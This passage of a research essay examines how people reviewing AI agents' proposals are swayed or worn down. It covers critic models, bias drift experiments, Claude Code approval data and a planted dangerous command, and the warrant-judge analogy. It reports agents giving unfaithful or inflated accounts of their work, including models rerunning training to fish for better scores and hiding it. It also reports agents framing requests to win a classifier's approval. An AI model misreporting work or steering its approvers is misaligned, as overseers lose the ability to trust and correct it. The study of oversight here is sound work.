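k × p × a > (1 − p) × b.

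For example, suppose an approver who reads only the rationale accepts 60% of unsound proposals and refuses 15% of sound ones, close to the rates in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues. With a critic, she accepts 40% of unsound proposals and refuses 20% of sound ones. These last two figures are invented, and they make a equal to 0.20 and b equal to 0.05.

| Share of proposals that are unsound | False approvals prevented per 10,000 proposals | Extra wrongful refusals per 10,000 proposals | Critic is worthwhile if a false approval is worse by a factor of more than |
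|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 5% | 100 | 475 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 20 | 495 | 24.75 |

When half the proposals are unsound, as in an assigned consultancy, the critic prevents four false approvals for every sound proposal it blocks. When 1% are unsound, the same critic blocks about 25 sound proposals for each false approval it prevents. That could still be worthwhile for commands that delete live data, where one mistake may do more harm than hundreds of delays. It would be a waste of time for changes that a developer can undo in a minute.

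The calculation is very sensitive to b. If the critic's objections never led approvers to refuse a sound proposal, the critic would reduce harm at any error rate, and its only drawback would be the time spent running it and reading its output. At an error rate of 1%, lowering b from 0.05 to 0.01 would reduce the break-even factor from about 25 to about 5. Training a critic not to object to sound proposals can therefore help as much as training it to find more faults.

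Overall accuracy, the main measure in most of these experiments, is a poor guide to choosing between one advocate and two. If an agent is right 99% of the time, an approver who accepts everything is 99% accurate but stops no bad proposals. Experiments therefore need to measure separately how often approvers accept unsound proposals and how often they reject sound ones. Doing this under realistic conditions takes many reviews, because approvers who see bad proposals more often than they do at work may become more suspicious. If 1% of proposals are bad, each approver would have to review about 2,000 to see 20 bad ones.

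## Experiments on repeated exposure to an AI's judgements

An experiment on drift has to measure people's own judgements many times, ideally before they see the AI's answer to each case. Psychologists have done this with simple visual tasks in which the AI gives an answer but no reasons.

### Learning an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets. The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and favouring the more common answer is an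 easy way to predict inconsistent data. When the researchers trained it on random answers that were "more sad" 53% of the time, it answered "more sad" every time.

Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the program. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the program's and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the program disagreed. Their first answers show drift because they gave them before seeing the program's answer to that set. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone. With the program, "more sad" made up 50.7% of their first answers in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last. By then they had moved about three-quarters of the way from their starting rate to the program's.

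People paired with human partners showed no such rise. Their first answers were "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% when they worked alone. This comparison slightly favors human partners, because their answers were "more sad" only 54.8% of the time. That left less bias to learn, and a proportionally smaller shift would have been hard to detect in 50 people. The partner's label also affected the results. When the researchers presented the human answers as an AI's, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.0% to 54.6% over the six blocks. When they presented the program's answers as a person's, the share rose by about 5 points, less than half the rise when the program was correctly labelled as an AI.

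In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct figure, and another overestimated it by 25 points on average. Participants again answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate, so they could not copy it. In follow-up studies, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm and 50 only with the accurate one. The first group's estimates became biased to the right by about 5 points, while the second group's average error fell by 3.6 points, and both changes grew from block to block. The same process can therefore make people more accurate or more biased, depending on the AI.

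People were bad at noticing this influence. In the main version of the dot experiment, they said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. An approver's assurance that her standards haven't changed is therefore weak evidence that they haven't.

Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a biased AI's answers can be rational if the AI seems better at the task. In the face task, the AI was right about 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people whose answers had trained it (about 63%).

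### After the AI is switched off

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether an AI's influence persists by withdrawing its help partway through a simulated medical diagnosis task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. The instructions gave them the rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. A fictitious AI labelled each sample. Its labels were correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

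Participants then classified more samples without the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the procedure with some changes, including an AI that was wrong about samples with 60% dark cells instead. The table gives participants' error rates on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase, without AI |
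|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | AI in first phase | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second experiment | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | AI in first phase | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third experiment | AI in first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third experiment | No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

People stopped making some of the errors once they lost the AI's help, so they had partly just been following its labels. The remaining errors suggest a change in how people judged. Well-founded trust in the AI is a poor explanation, because people working alone misclassified under 2% of all samples in the first phase of the second 2023 experiment, while the AI misclassified 17%. General tiredness or lost skill is also a poor explanation, because either would have caused errors on other difficult samples too. In the 2023 experiments, people who had lost the AI's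 help misclassified only 1% or 2% of the mirror-image samples, which had 60% dark cells and were about as hard to judge.

The bias also spread to samples the AI had never labelled. The second phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the third 2023 experiment, people who had started with the AI classified 74% of these in the direction of its bias, while people who had started alone did so for 53%.

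Vicente and Matute considered whether people were merely slow to start paying full attention again. If so, they should have made fewer errors as the second phase went on. In the third experiment, errors did not decrease significantly, which suggests that people had learned a new rule from the AI.

Neither noticing the AI's mistakes nor first working without it protected people from being swayed. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations. The group that began without the AI had an error rate of 7% on the critical samples, which rose to 37% once the AI was on. However, this group had practiced alone on only forty samples, so approvers with years of engineering experience may be harder to sway.

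People also differed widely. Where the error rate after the AI's withdrawal averaged 33%, the standard deviation was 38 percentage points, so some people must have adopted the AI's rule almost completely and many others hardly at all. An organisation would need to test its approvers individually.

These are the closest results to the most demanding test of approver capture, in which people review new cases without the agent's rationales. But the second phase took place within the same short study, and the participants were volunteers who were not treating real patients. Glickman and Sharot also leave open whether the bias they measured lasts. Vicente and Matute cite one case from real work. Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians had unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. They believe the clinicians had intuitively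 worked out the criteria behind the predictions. A case study cannot establish that this was the cause, but it suggests that the effect can also occur outside experiments with coloured cells.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An agent's written rationale can influence opinions in ways that a label can't. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

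People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in a given sentence that it was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. More importantly, in a survey shortly afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect, but the task took only about six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose own view the assistant opposed, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

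This experiment shows that opinions changed after one task, but it doesn't show whether they drift over many. The assistant's influence was visible from the first sentence and did not grow after that, so Jakesch and colleagues doubt that its arguments gradually convinced people. They suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. If so, an approver who lets the agent draft her review comments is at greater risk of capture than one who only reads its rationale.

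A larger study from the same research group, published in March 2026, supports part of this explanation. More than 2,500 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, and those with a biased assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that suggestions offered during writing changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. An approver reading a finished rationale is seeing a ready-made argument, so the half-point shift probably overstates the risk to her.

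But people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too, so writing the AI's words cannot be the whole explanation. Reading and considering a suggestion may be enough to change someone's view. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in 2026, those who accepted none started further from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift more surprising.

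### Whether warnings help

The evidence on warnings conflicts. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the 2026 writing experiments, says "nothing helped" when he told people before and after writing that the AI was biased.

Vicente and Matute had more success in reducing how often people copied an AI's errors on tissue samples. In their first 2026 experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong copied its errors on 13% of the critical samples. The rate was 20% for people who read that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who read neither. Only the difference between the 13% and 29% groups was significant, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced these errors from about 30% to 17% while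 the AI was on, and from about 28% to 14% after it was turned off.

Warnings looked less effective in the third experiment. While the AI was on, the error rate was 32% for warned people and 35% for unwarned people. Once it was off, the rates were 15% and 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute interpreted this as evidence that the warning protected people, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the benefit is uncertain. Warnings did not clearly reduce the tendency to extend the AI's bias to ambiguous samples in any of the three experiments.

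Warnings can also work in conversation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Some first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed, and the chatbot persuaded them less. However, it was arguing for the consensus view among economists, so the warning made them more resistant to claims that were probably true. An approver given a similar warning might refuse sound proposals.

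The results may be mixed because people who are warned to be careful aren't told what to check. Someone looking at a tissue sample can compare the colours and see that the label is wrong, but someone writing about the death penalty has no similar way to check. If so, a warning on an approval screen would help most where the approver can quickly check the rationale against the diff or the live system.

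### Telling drift from other changes

None of these studies followed, over weeks or months, people who review AI agents' work, and none used rationales written to obtain approval. The claim that agent-written rationales change approvers' standards is therefore an inference from related tasks. A direct test would have to rule out several other reasons why an approver might catch fewer bad proposals after six months than in her first week.

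| Explanation | What has changed | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded trust | She checks less because the agent has usually been right | She checks more after learning of a mistake, and judges as well as before when she works alone |
| Loss of skill | She can no longer find faults she used to find | Working alone, she overlooks faults and also refuses more sound proposals |
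| Fatigue | She pays less attention | Her errors increase during a session and fall after rest, whoever wrote the rationale |
| Slow return of attention | She is still used to having help | Her errors fade over successive cases without the agent |
| Changed standards | She accepts risks she used to refuse | Rested and working alone, she finds the fault but approves the proposal anyway |

Asking approvers to list what they have noticed before they make a decision would help distinguish a change in standards from fatigue or loss of skill. Suppose a proposed database change has no rollback plan (a way to undo the change if it fails). An approver who is tired or has lost skill may not notice. An approver whose standards have changed notices but doesn't think it matters. Fatigue is a likely cause if detection falls during one long coding session, but it is a poor explanation for lower standards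 on a Monday morning.

A person's standard can also change for the better, as it did for the people who worked with the accurate dot algorithm. If an approver has correctly learned from the agent that a certain kind of change is harmless, her approvals should better match what later happens in the live system.

In the face and tissue tasks, both answers took the same effort, so tired people had no reason to prefer the AI's answer. But an approver who is tired, rusty or overconfident will usually say yes, which is also the answer the agent argues for. A rise in false approvals therefore fits every explanation in the table.

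Jakesch and colleagues used two assistants that lean in opposite directions, and a similar design could help separate the influence of an agent's rationales from fatigue and loss of skill. An organisation could randomly assign its approvers to two versions of an agent that propose the same changes and write accurate rationales. The first version would mention rollback plans only in passing, and the second would treat them as essential. After three months, both groups would judge the same 40 new changes without seeing any rationales. Twenty of these changes would lack a rollback plan that the organisation's policy requires. If approvers in the first group approved an average of 12 of those 20 and approvers in the second group approved 5, fatigue and loss of skill could not easily explain the gap, because both groups would have done the same amount of work on the same proposals.

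## What records of deployed AI agents show

Agents in everyday use generate far more approvals than any experiment could, but the records rarely show which approvals were mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic published figures from Claude Code to support making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode an AI classifier decides whether to allow each risky action, a decision Claude Code previously left to the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

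### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without looking, although it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the 30 dangerous ones.

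Users rejected 39% of plans even though plans consist mostly of the agent's own prose, which is evidence that they don't always defer to the agent. The rejections don't prove that users read plans more carefully than commands, because users have many reasons to send a plan back, including a preference for another approach, and nobody knows whether they rejected the right plans.

Many users also consent before the agent has asked for anything. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The agent's rationale for a command can't have persuaded these users to approve it, because they agreed before the rationale existed. The growth might reflect falling standards,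 but people with good reason to trust the agent would write the same rules.

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The rise to 97% can't establish that users' standards drifted, because other things may have changed between the two counts.

### A planted command

An experiment avoids the base-rate problem if the researchers know which request is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

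Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this drop, but part of it may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so make up a larger share of testers later on.

The 13.6% detection rate is not reassuring, but the rate in ordinary work could be higher. It was measured on hired testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier beats human review.

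If users in ordinary use caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% and refused nothing else, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all requests were dangerous (0.03 / 0.136). That is implausible for routine coding, so most refusals probably have other causes, and a rise in refusals would not prove that users had become more vigilant.

Nobody varied the rationale in this study, so it shows inattention but cannot isolate the effect of framing. Anthropic's engineers came closer to testing framing when they designed the classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose or tool output. In Anthropic's earlier article, the engineers explain that an agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly agreed. When they included the prose and tool output, the classifier performed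 worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. They think a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.

This comparison is limited evidence about people because the engineers added two kinds of text at once, tested only 52 cases, and used a language model as the approver. But it suggests that an approver's context should come from the user rather than the agent. A version of the approver that saw only commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Adding the user's own messages corrected that problem without any explanation from the agent.

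The classifier still missed 17% of the 52 cases in that earlier evaluation. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite shared history. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

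### What reviewers read, skip and infer

Approval logs don't show what someone looked at before approving. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked their 17 developers about this in the summer of 2025. The developers put considerable effort into planning with the agent, then rarely watched it work. Several treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent then did. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that they did not care what the agent did in between. This resembles the mistake in the laboratory studies of agents' records, where people accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable.

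Developers also skimmed the agent's reasons and its closing summary. One described reading an explanation, glancing at the work that followed, and concluding that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". A developer who checks this way can tell when the agent departed from its stated intention but not whether the intention was wrong, because the developer is judging the work by the agent's own account. This is the closest the field evidence comes to showing an approver who sees a case as the agent presents it.

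Developers relied most on agents in areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and found that the lines "looked legit". Putting the diff at the top of an approval screen would not have helped this developer much. Another developer became more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, but that agreement is weak evidence if both agents make the same mistakes.

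But one developer who built software for use within larger systems read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Others reviewed prototypes lightly and important code strictly. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' company, and each described their habits in a single interview. The study therefore shows which shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or whether anyone's standards have drifted.

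At one London startup, it became unclear who was approving code changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) analysed twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, where Manji is the technical lead. Agents wrote most of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes with a description attached). From 3 October, a second account had to approve each one before it could enter the main codebase. Excluding routine bot updates, 263 changes entered after that date, and all of them met the rule. But for 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

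An agent had reviewed these 71 changes beforehand and confirmed that the automated tests had passed. In some cases it relayed Manji's decision, and in others he had left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can establish whether a person used their own judgement on a given change, as approver capture requires.

The company's two other engineers did review changes, and Manji surveyed both. One usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". This engineer had review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings before posting it. Manji points out that someone who checks an agent's findings may miss the same problems the agent missed. The arrangement adds a second account of the change, also written by an AI system.

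Both engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. In one case, automated checks had passed, but a test failed in three of the engineer's five runs. Reviews that only confirmed earlier checks added little. The engineer who found the failing test also approved two other changes on condition that someone first fix a figure that the software would wrongly accept as valid. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, without the condition, and the changes went in without the fix.

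### When the output looks right

Checking the final result can fail even when the reviewer knows the correct answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the authors' fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, then average the results across the group.

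The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. A reviewer who saw only the output would have approved a method that could go badly wrong on the next set of flies.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also used a quick visual check on a task that classified leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a plot of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. This check relies on knowledge of flies rather than on the agent's explanation.

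But it would miss some errors. Ryo described how an agent might move data between two programming languages, one of which numbers video frames from zero and the other from one. Every label would then be on the wrong frame, but the lines would still alternate and the code would run without raising an error.

Most approvers have less expertise, fewer known answers to check against and less time to reconstruct the agent's work than the laboratory had. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Few people would read all of that before approving the answer. Passi and Singh consider an agent's own explanation of what it did, though quicker to read, a poor substitute for a usable record.

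### How accurate agents' accounts are

Relying on an agent's account does harm only when the account is wrong or leaves out something important. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim conflicted with the record or went beyond what it supported. Even a long report needed only one such claim to count, so 37% is not the share of claims that were false.

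In one session, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. But the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table, because each one began with a comment. The developer discovered the problem only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer objected, and found that 69% overstated the success of the work. On average, dealing with such a problem took another 4.3 messages from the developer and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. Claims that nobody challenged matter more for approval, and they may differ from the ones in this sample.

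Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, found similar overstatement in longer research reports (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for training language models and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

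Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method is useless. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, for example, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own.

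The reports also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods came from earlier work or barely helped. Owen and Bye judge that these passages were not directly untrue. As with Codex's report on its classifier, checking each statement would not have exposed the problem. The researchers had to examine every result themselves, which removed part of the benefit of delegating the work. The test covered few models and a single research problem, so it can't show how often ordinary reports mislead this much.

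Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with logs. It found nine unsupported reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion conflicted with the logs. An approver can reasonably accept an agent's statement that it could not finish and focus her checking on statements that everything works.

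Agents may also overstate their work more when a task is too large for them to complete. In the tests in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. By contrast, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents short instructions in small code collections, each with a tempting shortcut. Most of the 14 set-ups had no run, out of 12, in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. An agent's good record on small tasks may therefore lead its approver to trust its reports on large ones too much.

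### Whether maintainers accept misleading descriptions

Public pull requests can show how people respond to agents' accounts of their work, but the record has a serious gap because a maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without commenting. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular code repositories. They found no recorded review for 61%, and their counts imply that a person took part in reviewing only 16%.

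In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans', so the low rate of review doesn't by itself suggest neglect of agents' work. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work.

Other findings also suggest that maintainers do not simply defer to agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. One of these studies compared Claude Code's pull requests with human-written ones from the same authors and projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

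Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied what happens when a pull request's description does not match its code. They scored 23,247 pull requests written by agents on whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this score, 406 (1.7%) were badly mismatched. Maintainers accepted 28% of these, compared with 80% of the rest. The mismatched pull requests that were accepted took an average of 56 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for the others.

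Much of the gap in these figures comes from one agent, which weakens the apparent evidence that maintainers catch misleading accounts. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3% of them. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates work out at about 62% for mismatched requests and 83% for the rest. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and signs of unfinished work, which suggests that many of the mismatched requests were abandoned drafts. The mismatched requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, which would be unexpected if reviewers had spotted and disputed false claims. After adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, the researchers still found that mismatched requests were accepted less often and merged more slowly.

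The delay is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) covers a similar collection in which typical pull requests merged within a few minutes, and describes merging there as largely automated.

The 1.7% is also a poor estimate of how often descriptions mislead. In a sample of 600 that people checked, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches they found. It cannot detect subtly false claims, such as that a change makes a program faster when it doesn't. Yang and colleagues found far more faulty reports partly because they checked individual claims against the record of the work. Among the pull requests that people judged at least partly mismatched, the most common fault was describing changes the agent had not made (45%). Another 22% left out significant changes.

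Claims about speed are harder to judge from the code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. They reran 30 that maintainers had merged. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. Of 23 rejected attempts that the researchers could run, only six delivered the claimed improvement. Maintainers may therefore have been somewhat able to pick the better attempts, although the researchers selected and tested the two groups differently.

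Qi and colleagues detected no difference between the descriptions of merged and rejected fixes, or between the tests or measurements that agents supplied with them. If persuasive prose drove acceptance, the descriptions should differ. Acceptance instead depended strongly on the agent's history in the repository, rising from about a third to 70% as its record of merged work grew. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research that links the style of descriptions to merging, but agents that write differently may also code differently, so style may not explain the link.

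The effect of an agent's history looks more like trust in a familiar contributor than persuasion by a particular rationale. That trust is justified only if earlier merges were a good test of the agent's work. In one example, an agent reported that it had cut a calculation's running time from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the change, and one of them merged it 1.1 hours after submission. Neither reported repeating the measurement. Even if the speed-up had not been real, the merge would have improved the agent's record and made its next claim easier to accept.

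## Judges who hear only the applicant

Police in the United States usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home, and the application resembles an AI agent's request for approval. The officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts that justify the search, and a busy judge reads it and grants or refuses the warrant. The proceeding is ex parte, meaning the judge hears only the applicant, because a suspect who knew about the search could hide the evidence.

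A judge can't inspect the evidence behind the affidavit, whereas someone approving an AI agent's action can often open the diff. But the judge has the advantage that an officer who lies to her commits a crime, while an agent faces no punishment for misdescribing a command.

### Three minutes per warrant

*Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of warrants, analysed 33,465 applications that officers in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Officers fill in a template with the facts, the place to search and a description of their own experience. The judge on call then receives an alert. Her review time runs from when she opens the file until she either refuses and gives a reason, or approves and sends back a warrant that the software has already mostly filled in.

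Judges approved over 93% of applications at the first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those withdrawn. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Electronic forms probably didn't cause the haste, because observers at 84 warrant proceedings in a 1985 study recorded a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

An affidavit's length had almost no correlation with the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests "a perfunctory reading". But a few extreme values can hide a relationship in this kind of correlation, and some approvals in the data took many hours, perhaps because the judge had left the file open. When the researchers adjusted for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, every 600 extra words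 added about a minute. The medians for different types of crime also suggest that judges spend longer on longer affidavits. The last column below divides median length by median time.

| Type of crime | Median length, in words | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, mostly drink-driving | 659 | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
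| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3 min 49 s | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3 min 25 s | 411 |

The pace is still fast. Adults average about 238 words a minute when reading non-fiction, so the median affidavit, at 979 words, would take just over four minutes. The facts alone, about 465 words, would take about two. A judge who reads at that speed and approves in the median time of 2 minutes 50 seconds can read the facts once, with less than a minute left to weigh them and issue the warrant. de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed, or did not fully read, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

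Refusals took much longer, with a median of almost seven minutes. In principle they should be quicker, because a judge can refuse at the first missing element but has to read everything before approving. The researchers infer that judges open the file expecting to approve it. Some of the extra time may be spent writing the reason for the refusal.

### Defects in approved warrants

The legal test for a search is probable cause, which requires facts that would lead a careful person to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 approved warrants chosen at random and, as they expected, found a few that should have failed. In one case, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked to take DNA from both people in the car, without explaining what the DNA would prove. In another, an officer had traced an illegal video to one person's internet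 account and got permission to search everyone who lived at the address, although he had no evidence against the others and relied on his experience of similar cases.

Minor defects were more common. Some warrants had no address or were hard to understand, usually, it seemed, because the judge had issued the officer's wording unchanged.

The researchers then read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits for these warrants were about as long as the rest. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without announcing themselves, based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a form on which the officer had mistakenly entered a rose gold iPhone as the place to search. The warrant repeated the mistake and named no owner, so on its face it let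 police seize anyone's rose gold iPhone.

The researchers don't say how many of the 231 warrants should have failed, so the sample can't provide a rate of false approvals. They also knew that a judge had approved every warrant they read, and that she had spent less than a minute on each one in the second group. Knowing this may have made them quicker to find fault.

### Whether good applications explain the approvals

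A high approval rate may have an innocent explanation, since officers have good reason to drop weak applications before a judge sees them. They gain nothing from an application that fails, and an officer whose evidence courts repeatedly throw out may face a transfer or demotion. In some districts, prosecutors also routinely check the drafts.

The eventual approval rate of 98% also counts revised drafts. Of every 100 Utah applications, about ten failed at first because the judge refused them or the officer withdrew them, and about seven of those ten later succeeded. These later approvals reflect careful review if the officers added missing facts, but persistence if they only reworded the request. Nobody can tell which happened, because the researchers could not obtain the text of any refused draft.

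They also had no independent standard for how many applications should pass, the same difficulty as with the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. The law doesn't supply one. In a 1982 survey that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, 166 judges said how certain they had to be to find probable cause. Their answers averaged about 45% but ranged from 10% to 90%.

Differences between judges are the best evidence that good applications don't fully explain the high approval rates. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly everything and others less than 80%. If two judges receive equally good applications and one approves 98 in 100 while the other approves 80, they must disagree about at least 18 of them. At least one judge is therefore making mistakes, however carefully the officers screened their requests, though the figures don't show which one.

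The real applications may not have been equally good across judges, because judges worked in shifts and courts did not assign cases at random. Chance also exaggerates the extremes, since some judges in the comparison had made little more than 30 decisions. But another bias probably makes the gap look too small. Several officers said they had held applications back until a more favourable judge came on duty. This would send lenient judges more weak applications and should lower their approval rates.

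Applicants also screen their own requests according to the scrutiny they expect. If judges become less strict, officers have less reason to drop a weak request, and the innocent explanation, that officers filter out weak requests themselves, gradually becomes less true. An AI agent may have no reason to hold back a weak proposal unless its training penalizes refused proposals, and such training may reward persuasive rationales as well as sound proposals.

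### Signs of deference and drift

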